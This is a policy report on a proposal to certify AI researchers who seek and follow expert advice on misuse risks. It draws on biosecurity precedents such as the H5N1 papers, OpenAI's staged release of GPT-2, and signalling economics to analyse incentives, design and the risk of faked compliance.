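# Certifying AI research that follows expert risk advice: incentives, design and precedents

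## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long shared their papers, code and trained models openly. Most of this work carries little danger, but some of it could help people do harm. Fraudsters, for example, can use a method for cloning voices. A researcher who sees such a risk can delay publication, leave out details, restrict access or drop the project. A proposal from around 2020 would publicly reward those choices. Researchers would ask outside experts how their work might cause harm, act on the advice before release, and receive a certificate showing that they had done so.

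### What publishing pays and what caution costs

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, points out in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that formal publication leads to jobs, tenure, grants, citations and prestige. A researcher who withholds a result earns none of these for it, and people outside the team seldom learn of the decision. Speaking up about a risk can also hurt researchers. They may fear that a funder will be scared off, that a conference will reject the paper on ethical grounds, or that a rival will publish first during a long review.

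Biology has the same imbalance. Writing for the security organisation NTI (2018), Indira Nath and Jaime Yassif described how universities, funders and academic prestige push scientists to publish, while few incentives favour holding off on risky work. They suggested a seal of approval as a remedy.

The Partnership on AI's project page on publication norms gives hypothetical cases. An organisation delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. A team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require public data. A talented young researcher chooses an employer with no risk review because publishing everything is better for a career. In each case, the careful party is put at a disadvantage, and the people who might have been harmed never find out that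 anyone protected them.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose by coming second in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Journals in the field require researchers to deposit their results in a shared data bank, which keeps each deposit hidden until around the date of publication. The hidden period let them find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure without knowing of each other. The losing projects were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but their papers received 21 percent fewer citations. The losing scientists' later work also received 20 percent fewer citations, or 34 percent fewer for novices.

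Those losses are far from total, since the second paper still received 44 percent of the pair's citations. Scientists expect much worse. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey by Hill and Stein predicted a 59 percent loss of citations. They also put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27 percent, while the data showed 3 percent. Researchers act on the loss they fear, so a certificate has to outweigh that loss. Fear also speeds up the work. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that in the most competitive races, scientists deposited their findings two months sooner than they did for lower-priority proteins. A team in that much of a hurry has little time to consult anyone about risk.

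The figures apply only roughly to AI. They describe teams that were narrowly beaten to a result and then published in full. A researcher who redacts the central method or waits a year gives up more than those teams did. Most structural biologists also say they rarely circulate preprints, whereas AI researchers routinely post them, so a rival in AI can claim a result almost as soon as it exists.

### The basic notions

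*Dual-use research* has legitimate aims, but other people could use its results to cause serious harm. The World Health Organization applies the idea to the life sciences, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) called for a similar category in AI. Without the word "serious", the definition would cover almost any general method in AI, because almost all of them have some bad use. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, observed that the ordinary goals of a whole field can be open to abuse. For example, software that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them at scale.

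In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Ovadya and Whittlestone adapted his typology to machine learning. A product hazard is finished software that anyone can use to cause harm. A data hazard is code, models or training data that someone with some technical skill could misuse. An attention hazard arises from pointing people towards a harmful idea, such as using a cloned voice for telephone fraud, even without any technical content. The remedies can conflict. Staying silent about voice cloning keeps the idea from some criminals, but telephone companies may not block faked numbers unless the public is worried.

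*Expert risk advice* here means a written judgement by qualified outsiders on how a piece of research could cause harm and what to do about it. Such advice can offer more choices than "publish" or "do not publish". For example, Ovadya and Whittlestone listed release options under three headings.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What to release | A system that runs, or one that others can modify; source code; training data; trained models; the paper itself; ideas about harmful uses. Most of these can come in fuller or thinner versions. |
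| When to release it | At once; on a date fixed in advance; after periodic reviews of the risk; after an outside event, such as another team's replication; or in stages, with each version more powerful than the last. |
| Who receives it | The public; people who apply and pass a case-by-case check; people or organisations with a recognised "release safety level"; or trusted groups that share a repository. |

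*Staged release* means publishing a model or result in steps and reviewing the harm between them. It is the best-known option because OpenAI used it for its GPT-2 language model in 2019. The Partnership on AI presented the options as ways to make misuse harder and allow time for defences, and none of them guarantees permanent safety. They do let an expert give specific advice, such as publishing a paper now and holding back the trained model for six months, and someone else can later check whether the team followed it.

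This report also distinguishes four kinds of approval. A *certificate*, or seal, is a public statement by a body other than the researcher that the researcher's work met stated criteria. The *certifier* is the body that awards, renews and withdraws it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, uses much the same definition for AI systems. An *endorsement* expresses approval but need not rest on fixed criteria or any check, as when a laboratory head praises a careful colleague. *Accreditation* is an accreditor's recognition that a certifier or an institution is competent to do its work. A *licence* is a permission without which an activity is unlawful, whereas researchers can decline to seek a certificate and carry on as before.

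### Where the idea came from

Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote about synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video and text that software generates or alters. They recommended that funders support expert evaluation of research proposals, at the researchers' request and possibly for a fee, because few machine-learning researchers know how to assess hazards. They also wanted to trial systems for vetting people who ask for sensitive material, which researchers were then doing through improvised web searches. One of their options, release safety levels, comes close to certification, since an applicant would undergo an audit and then gain access to everything at a given level. But this would certify the people who receive research, without rewarding researchers for being careful in producing it.

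That reward seems to first appear in AI on the project page of the Partnership on AI. The page is undated but describes a 2020 conference rule on impact statements as recent. It proposes a pool of experts whom researchers could consult about difficult publication decisions, under strict non-disclosure agreements. The pool might include computer security experts, social scientists, ethicists, risk analysts, representatives of affected communities and science fiction writers. In one sentence, which begins with "Perhaps", the page suggests a "certification or stamp of approval" for researchers and organisations that act on the experts' advice. It specifies no criteria, no period of validity and no penalty for breaking a commitment.

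The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which prepared a report for the same project after two workshops in May 2020, favoured outside expert panels too. It sketched a scoring method in which peer reviewers would rate the likelihood of each listed risk from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a severity weight, and add up the results. A paper whose average total passed a threshold could face rejection, expert discussion or stricter terms of publication. The institute also raised an early objection to seals of any kind, arguing that impact statements could turn into an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research and that publication in a respected venue already works as a "metaphorical seal of approval" that shields a harmful paper from scrutiny.

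The Partnership on AI's white paper, issued in May 2021, no longer included the stamp among its six recommendations. The fourth recommendation is that research leaders commend people who identify negative consequences of AI research. The Partnership reasoned that the field will learn to anticipate harm only if researchers can discuss it without penalty. Such praise is a weaker instrument than a certificate because it comes from within the field and rewards only finding a risk, so a scientist could earn it and still publish everything. As further work, the Partnership proposed a database of experts and encouraged the field to explore an advisory body modelled on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use biology.

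All of these are early proposals, and as of October 2026 no organisation appears to certify AI research for following risk advice, though a small pilot could have escaped notice. The closest existing example is a certificate that the AI company Anthropic holds under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The audit firm Schellman issued it under accreditation from ANAB. According to a reference note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the certificate covers research and development that supports the company's services, and the document listing its controls is not public. Such a certificate concerns how a company manages its AI work in general, not whether a given team took advice about a given paper.

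Some newer thinking favours compulsory checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a scheme much closer to a licence, in which high-risk organisations and researchers would have to submit their results to verification authorities before publication. The authorities would check that the work was not banned.

### The argument for a certificate

The proposals leave their reasoning mostly implicit. Spelled out, the case for a certificate rests on five premises:

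1. Someone can define what it means to comply with expert risk advice.
2. The certificate is worth more to a researcher than compliance costs.
3. The certificate changes what researchers do, and does not merely mark those who were already careful.
4. A certifier can award it on sound advice at a bearable cost.
5. Someone finds the breaches, and the certifier stays honest.

If all five hold, more researchers will seek advice and follow it, and the public will face less risk from what they release. The argument depends on all of them, and there are reasons to doubt each.

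Defining compliance requires some agreement on what counts as a hazard, and there is little even in biology, where the debate is older. The biosecurity specialist James Diggans, in remarks that the US National Academies reported, called for "more formal norms" on how to define a significant information hazard. AI adds further problems. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out that two harmless-looking papers can combine into something dangerous, and that a field can advance in steps so small that no single one looks like the step to stop at. So a researcher could follow good advice on every paper and still contribute to the harm.

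The certificate has to be valuable enough to persuade researchers who would give up a lot by complying. A researcher whose work poses almost no risk gives up almost nothing, while someone with a striking and dangerous result may have to sacrifice the best paper of their career. A modest reward would therefore attract the first researcher but not the second, whose conduct matters far more. It would also produce a *selection effect*, a difference between certified and uncertified groups that comes from who joins rather than from what joining does. Certified laboratories might have a better safety record simply because careful laboratories applied.

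Expert risk advice takes time from people who have little to spare. The Partnership on AI noted that the peer review system is already overstretched, that reviewers generally receive no direct pay, and that experts from outside the field may have no employer willing to pay for their time. In an interview reported in *Should all AI research be published?* (Harris, 2021), Rosie Campbell, who led the white paper, argued that norms must intrude on research as little as possible if researchers are to adopt them. But a review that asks too little of researchers may miss serious risks.

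Weak checking does more harm than a weak incentive. A scheme that only certifies people who were careful anyway wastes some money, but one that misses breaches creates *false assurance*, meaning that people trust the certificate more than the checks justify. Companies could exploit this. The Partnership's project page describes a firm that calls its secrecy responsible publication when the real purpose is to protect intellectual property, and a certificate would give such a firm outside confirmation of that claim.

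### Whether a voluntary scheme can stand alone

Even a well-run certificate does nothing about researchers who never apply. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the defector problem: when some groups agree to hold back, those that ignore the agreement gain an edge. People who do ask for advice may not follow it either. In the dispute over research on the spread of H5N1 bird flu between mammals, the NSABB, a respected board with only advisory power, first recommended that the details of the mutations not be published. In an account published by the National Academies, Michael Imperiale, one of the board's first members, recalled that the journals, the scientists and the National Institutes of Health did not follow this advice. According to the Partnership's white paper, however, the board reversed its position after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody knows whether the parties would have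 obeyed the original advice.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) concludes that voluntary risk assessment of AI models trained on biological data "will not be sufficient", because developers are under pressure to publish quickly, they lack biosecurity expertise, and there are no standard methods. A certificate might ease the pressure and bring in the expertise, but it would not cover developers who chose not to seek one.

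A voluntary scheme may therefore need the support of *gatekeepers*, bodies that control something researchers need, such as publication, funding, data or materials. If a journal or funder asked for the certificate, researchers would have a stronger reason to get it. But each gatekeeper that joined would also bring the certificate closer to a licence in practice. The scheme would then face an objection that NTIA recorded against mandatory certification of AI systems, which is that established companies can bear the cost of approval more easily than newcomers.

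## What the certificate would attest

The case for a certificate starts from the premise that someone can define what it means to comply with expert risk advice. A certifier could attest to any of four things:

- The researchers sought advice.
- They followed it.
- Where they did not follow it, they gave a reasoned reply.
- The work they released is safe.

The certificate would attest that a research team sought expert risk advice and followed it. It would not attest that the research is safe, which is what the public cares about most, because nobody can establish that when a paper is published. Whether a new voice-cloning method does harm, for example, depends on who uses it, what they combine it with, and how quickly banks and telephone companies respond. The request for advice, the advice and the team's response are all documented before publication, so a certifier can compare the advice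 with what the team released.

### What a certifier can check at publication

Proof that researchers asked for advice is worth little by itself, because a team could receive a grave warning and publish everything anyway. It is worth more to show that they followed the advice, provided the advice was specific enough to check. "Consider the effects on vulnerable groups" is too vague. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what researchers share on an eight-level scale, from a mere idea to a ready-made product. If an adviser tells a team to stop at the fourth level, a detailed paper, the certifier can search the team's public repositories for anything beyond it. Time limits are harder to certify, because if an adviser asks a team to hold back a trained model for six months, the certifier can confirm at publication only that the model is absent. The certificate would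 stay provisional until the certifier checked again later.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to reject advice. The adviser may have misread the method, or the worrying detail may already be in a textbook. If the certifier accepts any reply, it would have to accept a bare "we disagree", but if it rules on who is right, it becomes a second adviser. The certifier could instead ask the original adviser whether the reply addresses the point, and publish the reply with the certificate unless the reply would reveal dangerous information.

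All of this depends on what the adviser saw. The Partnership on AI warned that if reviewers judge a paper by the risks its authors list, the authors will be tempted to conceal the serious ones. They might also play down how new the work is to escape closer scrutiny. A team seeking a certificate has the same temptation, and it could show the adviser a paper without mentioning the accompanying model. So the certificate should list the material the adviser reviewed. For a voice-cloning project, it might state that two advisers examined the paper, code and trained model in March, that they advised the team to withhold the model until September and warn telephone companies before releasing it, and that the team did both.

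Most certificates would probably record that advisers asked for no changes. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports two surveys of biomedical research by investigators at the US National Institutes of Health. One team screened 3,444 annual progress summaries and flagged 2.9 percent as having dual-use potential. Another screened 734 research registrations and flagged 1.6 percent as possibly belonging to a more dangerous category, but on closer review it found none whose data or products anyone could readily use to harm the public. The share could be higher in AI, which has no agreed list of dangerous topics, but if it is similarly low, nearly all certificates would go to teams that were asked to change nothing. A certifier would have to distinguish "no change advised" from "change advised and made", or the few researchers who gave something up would look the same as everyone else.

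### Paper, release, researcher, laboratory or institution

A release, meaning everything a team makes public on a given date, is a better unit to certify than a paper. Conferences and hiring committees already deal in papers, but much of the danger may lie in code or a trained model that the team posts months after the certifier has read the paper. Certifying releases would require a new check at each later stage, which adds work but matches the kind of advice experts can give.

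A researcher could keep a certificate when changing jobs, and it could cover projects that are never published. However, it would attest to past conduct, which does not guarantee that the researcher will be careful with the next paper. AI papers also tend to have several authors, any one of whom could post the model even if the others objected.

A certifier assessing a whole laboratory can ask for a list of its projects and check whether the group sought advice on the risky ones. The list also gives an adviser some chance of noticing two papers that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. But the laboratory writes the list and could leave off its riskiest project. For a university or a large company, a certifier can confirm little more than that rules exist and that someone is responsible for them.

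A certificate that researchers followed advice should apply to a single release, while a certificate that they habitually ask for advice is better applied to the laboratory.

### How existing AI certificates differ

Certificates for institutions already exist in AI, including the one Anthropic holds under ISO/IEC 42001. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies organisations against that standard, announced three schemes that are more specific on 14 October 2026. The table draws on Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

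| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | A certificate for the organisation |
| BSI risk management assessment | How well a developer identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product, model, module or system | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |
| BSI performance assessment for large language models | Whether a finished application, such as a chatbot, gives correct, consistent, relevant and non-toxic answers | An independent evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement |
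| BSI assessment for high-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, models and data, under the EU AI Act | Preparation for a formal assessment; BSI is running a pilot until it gains official designation |

The risk management assessment comes closest to the proposal, because a laboratory could apply for it before releasing a model. But it compares the developer's own handling of risk with general frameworks from the US standards agency NIST and from ISO. As Biometric Update describes the scheme, a firm could presumably earn the mark without consulting any outside expert on misuse. The performance assessment is further from the proposal, because a text generator would do well on it by writing fluent, relevant and polite messages, which would also make it useful to a fraudster.

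### Process or outcomes

A certificate for following advice attests to a process. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that certificates should rest on outcomes. They say people trust a car because independent tests show how it performs and someone tracks its faults once it is on the road, and that good factory procedures would not be enough. They rated ten instruments for governing AI, from laws to consumer labels, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance but "none" on impact, because a company could meet every requirement and still sell a product that helps nobody. They also worry that firms will treat a minimum standard as the target, since those that meet it have no reason to do more.

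As a remedy, they want independent bodies to assess deployed systems over time and give higher grades for stronger evidence of benefit. They think this is feasible because leading companies already keep much of the necessary data, such as monitoring logs and incident records.

Part of this objection applies directly to research. A team can follow bad advice exactly, and a certificate that it did so does not show whether the advice was good. The certifier should therefore keep words like "safe" and "trustworthy" off the seal.

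But the remedy does not work well for published research. A deployed system has an operator who can watch what it does, whereas anyone can use a published method without telling its author. Serious harm from any one paper is also rare. If one risky paper in a hundred leads to a disaster, 99 of every hundred careless authors will have records as clean as those of careful authors, and a certifier who looks only at outcomes cannot tell the two groups apart.

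Research can also cause harm long after it is published. In 1943 the botany student Arthur Galston published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that the United States sprayed in the Vietnam War. A certifier that waited to see the outcome of the thesis would have had to wait until that war. Holtcamp thinks a dual-use review would probably have let the thesis through, because it had nothing to do with military tactics.

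Hagendorff observed that the harm done by a new technology can rarely be attributed to a single paper, and gave the example of deepfakes, a danger that built up through many small inventions. He added, however, that researchers regularly publish findings that someone is almost certain to abuse directly. In those cases, a certifier could later review whether the advice had been too lenient.

Outcomes are more useful for judging advisers than for judging papers. Over several hundred releases, a certifier could compare its advisers' warnings with the incidents that followed, and correct any tendency to be too strict or too lax. It would still learn little from work that advisers persuaded people to withhold, because nobody can observe whatever harm its release would have caused.

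### When the advice changes

In late 2011, the biosecurity board NSABB reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of humans. In December the board unanimously advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish only after removing the information needed to replicate the experiments, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts.

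One of the board's first members later recalled that the journals and scientists did not follow this advice. Holtcamp's 2012 account describes more cooperation. The authors and both journals agreed to the redactions, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. The authors also joined a voluntary pause in such research, which the board's publication advice did not require. The plan was the main difficulty, as Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for sharing the details and that no agency was willing to do it.

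In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The authors supplied further data and revised their papers, and in March the board changed its advice. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended that Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

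What counted as compliance therefore depended on the date. In December it meant agreeing to the redactions, and for the next three months it meant waiting, because the advice relied on a private channel that nobody had built. From the end of March, Kawaoka could comply by publishing everything, and *Nature* put his paper online on 2 May. Fouchier could comply by revising his paper and leaving out any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

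An author who published in full in December would have broken the advice. The later reversal would not excuse this, because the board was then judging different manuscripts with new evidence. A certifier can handle such cases if it records the date of the advice and the version of the paper, and judges each release by the advice in force at the time. Advisers also need to say what happens if their plan fails. If the board had written "if no channel exists by March, ask us again", the authors would have known what to do.

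### Advisers who disagree, and advisers chosen for leniency

Those who voted on Fouchier's paper disagreed about its findings as well as about values. The majority believed that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that the altered viruses did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They thought the paper would enable misuse in the near term.

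If a certifier required researchers to satisfy the most cautious adviser, any one expert could block a paper, and Fouchier could not have earned a certificate by publishing. Under majority rule, he would have earned one, but a reader who saw only the seal would not learn that a third of the voters opposed publication. The better rule is to follow the majority and print the vote on the certificate, with the dissenters' reasons if they are safe to share.

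Because experts can disagree, a researcher who wants an easy answer could also consult three privately, receive two warnings and one approval, and send the certifier only the approval. The file would omit the warnings even though every document in it was genuine. To prevent this, the certifier could choose the advisers, or require researchers to open a file before they consult anyone and add all the advice they receive. Neither rule would prevent an informal chat from steering a researcher away from a strict adviser. Banning informal advice would be worse, because it would discourage the conversations that help researchers notice risks early.

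### When the developer sets the schedule, or a rival upsets it

OpenAI consulted extensively on the release of GPT-2, but there was no written advice for it to comply with. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model but released only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, explains that the company feared uses such as fake news and impersonation by email. Over those nine months, the company talked to other researchers and formed partnerships with four academic groups. One, at Cornell University, studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and another, at the Middlebury Institute, studied how extremists could misuse the model.

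A certifier could have attested that OpenAI sought outside views, but not that it followed them, because the company decided for itself what the findings meant and when to release the next version. OpenAI was also still forming its plan after the first model came out; MIT Technology Review dates the switch to "staged release" to May, three months later. Under the model-sharing agreement, partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds, but OpenAI did not need the partners' approval to publish. Some critics dismissed the process as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI had no independent judgement to show them. A written schedule from outside advisers, dated February, would have given OpenAI and its critics something to check the releases against.

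Such a schedule might not have lasted. By August, OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its staged release, to give the field a test case of the full process. If an adviser had told it in February to withhold the full model for two years, complying would by then have hurt the company considerably and protected hardly anyone.

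Advice can allow for this by lapsing after a stated event, which should be an actual public release of something comparable, not an announcement of one. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release his copy, in what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls deliberate defiance. Solaiman and colleagues record that he decided against it after talking to other researchers. Had OpenAI's obligation ended with his announcement, it would have ended over a release that never happened. The adviser should also confirm that the released work is comparable, because a team eager to publish will easily find resemblances. This still lets the least careful group in the field set the date for everyone else, but the certifier's only alternative is to hold careful teams to a secrecy that no longer protects anyone.

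### When nothing appears

A certifier can define compliance well enough for published work if the advice is specific and dated, it covers listed material, and any dissent and replies are recorded. Leahy may have been the most cautious of the people who copied GPT-2, but he decided against a release, so there was nothing to certify. Outsiders know about his decision only because he had announced his plans and then wrote about changing his mind. They would have no such record of a researcher who quietly dropped a project.

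This gap is serious because the researchers advised to publish nothing will tend to be those with the most dangerous results. A public notice would not solve it, because announcing that a named scientist has withheld a powerful method for a particular kind of attack would reveal that the method exists and roughly where to look.

One answer is a confidential record. The researcher deposits the manuscript, the adviser records how significant and how dangerous it seems, and the certifier confirms to an employer or funder, under a duty of secrecy, that the researcher gave up a real result. Structural biology's shared data bank shows that a field can keep dated deposits sealed, though only for short periods. An archive of dangerous AI research would be an obvious target for theft. The certifier could reduce that risk by keeping only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The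 code does not reveal the contents, but it lets the researcher prove later that the file existed on the date of deposit.

Secrecy also makes cheating easier. A researcher could present a failed project as a dangerous success, or a company could claim credit for restraint when it only wanted to protect a product. The adviser would therefore have to examine the work before the researcher claims any credit. A more troubling possibility is that people would produce dangerous results to earn credit for withholding them. The NSABB held that researchers should identify and manage dual-use problems well before a manuscript exists. A certifier could apply the same principle by giving as much credit for abandoning a project at the planning stage as for withholding a finished paper.

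A laboratory's certificate could include some of this work without describing it. For example, it might record that advisers reviewed forty projects over three years and asked for changes to six, and that the laboratory made all the changes. But in a small group, colleagues could probably guess which project had disappeared.

The other answer is to give awards to people for their conduct over many years, with citations that name no project. The judges would need access to the confidential records, and the public would have to trust the judges' account of what the winner had done. A young scientist who has just given up her best paper also cannot plan a career around a prize that only one or two people win each year. A confidential record could cover everyone who complied, but it would help her only if hiring committees agreed to count a paper they may never read.

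## How a certificate could reward caution

The second premise is that a certificate's benefits to a researcher outweigh the burden of compliance. Those benefits depend on people outside the laboratory, who would have to reward caution they did not see. In the 1970s, economists explained why qualities that others cannot see often go unrewarded and how people can prove they have them. With some changes, their models apply to research.

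### Why claims of caution earn little

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can destroy a market. In his example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car. But only the owner knows how good a car is, so all cars sell at the same price. If the price is 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them, and the average car on sale has a quality of 0.5. A buyer would pay at most 0.75 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw more of the better cars, and the average car still on sale is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, buyers value the average car on sale at three-quarters of that price, so nobody buys.

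Claims of caution in research have a similar problem. A funder that reads "we considered the risks of misuse" in two grant applications cannot tell which team spent three weeks on the question and which spent three minutes, so it gives both the same small credit. Akerlof pointed out that in such a market the benefits of good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. Similarly, a careful laboratory slightly improves the reputation of AI research in general but does all the extra work itself. Unlike a car owner, though, a researcher can choose how good their work is, so careful researchers will probably stay in the field but may take less care.

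Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who advocate certification, apply the lemons argument to AI companies. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 percent of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27 percent felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14 percent rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The answers suggest that these investors would reward care if they could recognise it, but answering a survey doesn't commit them to investing that way.

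With a certificate, one outside body can read a company's documentation and publish only its conclusion. Public disclosure is riskier, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that stays silent takes no such risk. The problem is worse for dangerous research, because full disclosure would spread the hazard.

Akerlof listed certification among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, along with guarantees, brand names and licences. He thought even the Nobel Prize served this purpose to some degree. He also warned that the certifying body has to be credible, since able pupils from unreliable schools cannot prove their ability. Such institutions, he added, can accumulate harmful power. A certifier of AI research would have some of that power if refusing a certificate could end a researcher's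 career.

### Who would value the certificate

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI and distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can discover a "credence attribute", such as bias in a hiring system, only by observing many cases or at great cost, and a "Potemkin attribute" only with inside information. Whether a team followed risk advice is usually a Potemkin attribute, because a paper published without its trained model looks the same whether the team withheld the model on advice or never got round to releasing it.

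A voluntary certificate also needs an audience that cares about the hidden quality, and several of the seven AI programmes that Cihon and colleagues surveyed had not yet found one. Malta launched a certificate for AI systems in the summer of 2020, expecting demand from government purchasers, businesses and consumers. By May 2021, nobody had applied. Queen's University in Canada had designed a two-day course on implementing AI principles, but it was unclear how much employers would value its certificate.

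The audience for a research certificate would be employers, funders, editors and peers. Nobody appears to have measured what any of them would give for it, but each has something to offer:

- Employers could count the certificate when they hire or promote. A company that fears scandal has some reason to, but a department that ranks candidates by their papers has little.
- Funders could renew grants more readily, or pay for the weeks that a review takes. They also share the blame if their money produces something dangerous.
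- Editors could waive a rule that all data and code must be public, so that a team does not lose a publication by following advice to withhold them.
- Peers could offer trust, for example by sharing unreleased models with a certified group. They cannot easily make up for lost citations, because they cannot cite a result they have never seen.

Akerlof's buyers suffer when they buy a bad car, but if a reckless researcher's method helps criminals clone voices, the victims are mostly strangers to the researcher's employer. The employer will therefore pay no more for caution than it expects the caution to save it, which may be a small fraction of what the caution is worth to the public. A public or charitable funder has more reason to pay the difference.

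### When a certificate identifies the careful

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how workers can prove an ability that employers cannot see. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and education does not change what they produce. Counting time and effort as well as money, an amount *y* of education costs a less able worker *y* and an abler one *y*/2. An employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

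Education therefore raises anyone's wage by 1. The less able worker would have to spend *y\** on it, and declines if *y\** is more than 1. The more able worker would spend only *y\**/2, and accepts if *y\** is less than 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers get educated, which confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more able.

Education sorts job applicants only because it is easier for the people the employer wants to find. Spence noted that one kind of ability may make education easier while another does not, which could be a serious problem for a research certificate. Careful laboratories probably find compliance easier, since they already keep good records and leave time for review. But the difficulty also depends on how dangerous the work is, so a careful laboratory with a risky method may find compliance harder than a careless one that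 works on harmless theory. If danger varies more than care, the certificate will mainly identify laboratories whose work was harmless. An employer could correct for this by comparing only laboratories that received similar advice.

Spence's model also shows how signalling can be wasteful. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and costs the abler ones more. If the two groups are equally large, everyone would be better off without the signal, because an employer who could not tell them apart would pay them all 1.5. Unlike education in this model, complying with good risk advice protects people even if employers learn nothing from it, but complying with useless advice would be just as wasteful.

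### An example in weeks of work

Suppose following expert advice sets a careful laboratory back the equivalent of 3 weeks of work and a careless one 10, including the delay and the risk that a rival publishes first. The table shows what each laboratory gains, in weeks of work, if it complies and receives a certificate.

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | 3 | 10 |
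| Gain if the certificate is worth 6 weeks | 3 | −4 |
| Gain if the certificate is worth 12 weeks | 9 | 2 |

At 6 weeks, only the careful laboratory applies. Outsiders can now recognise it, but conduct has changed little, since it might well have followed the advice anyway. At 12 weeks, the careless laboratory complies too, which is better for the public, but the certificate no longer shows which laboratory is careful by habit.

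The value of a certificate depends partly on how many laboratories have one. Suppose that 50 of 100 laboratories are careful, and that outsiders would give 12 weeks' worth of credit to any laboratory they knew to be careful and none to a careless one. Before any laboratory has a certificate, outsiders can't tell which are careful, so they give each one the average, 6 weeks. The first careful laboratory to get a certificate therefore gains 6 weeks. Once 40 careful laboratories have certificates, only 10 of the remaining 60 are careful, so outsiders give each uncertified laboratory 2 weeks and a certificate is worth 10. Once all 50 careful laboratories have certificates, outsiders give uncertified laboratories no credit, and a certificate is worth the full 12.

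At that point careless laboratories gain by complying, and more of them can be drawn in if the audience wants safe projects than if it wants careful people. A funder that wants safe projects cares only that the laboratory followed the advice, so it will keep giving certified laboratories 12 weeks of credit, and all the careless ones can join. An employer who wants careful people will give less credit as careless laboratories join. After about ten of them have joined, a certificate is worth only 10 weeks, which is no more than they lose by complying, so the other forty stay out.

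Growing suspicion also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Even if the scheme is voluntary, an independent researcher who cannot afford the fee, or a laboratory in a country without a certifier, will look more careless each time someone else gets a certificate.

A certification scheme could also fail to start. Spence found that a market can settle into a state where nobody acquires the signal. If employers expect little from a certificate, researchers do not apply, and employers never meet a certified researcher who might change their minds. Malta's lack of applicants is consistent with this, though the programme was less than a year old. A funder could get applications started by promising a fixed reward to the first applicants.

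### When faking pays

The example so far assumes that every certified laboratory complies honestly. A careless one might instead lie to the certifier, for instance by hiding a trained model it has already shared with friends. Suppose this takes one week of work. If the certifier finds out, the laboratory loses the certificate and also suffers a penalty worth 20 weeks, perhaps because funders stop trusting it. Measured in weeks, let *v* be the value of the certificate (12), *c* the work of complying (10), *f* the work of faking (1) and *L* the penalty (20). Let *p* be the probability of detection.

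An honest laboratory gains the value of the certificate minus the cost of compliance:

*v* − *c* = 12 − 10 = 2

A faker always pays *f*. It keeps the certificate with probability 1 − *p* and suffers the penalty with probability *p*, so on average it gains:

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pL* − *f* = *v* − *f* − *p*(*v* + *L*) = 11 − 32*p*

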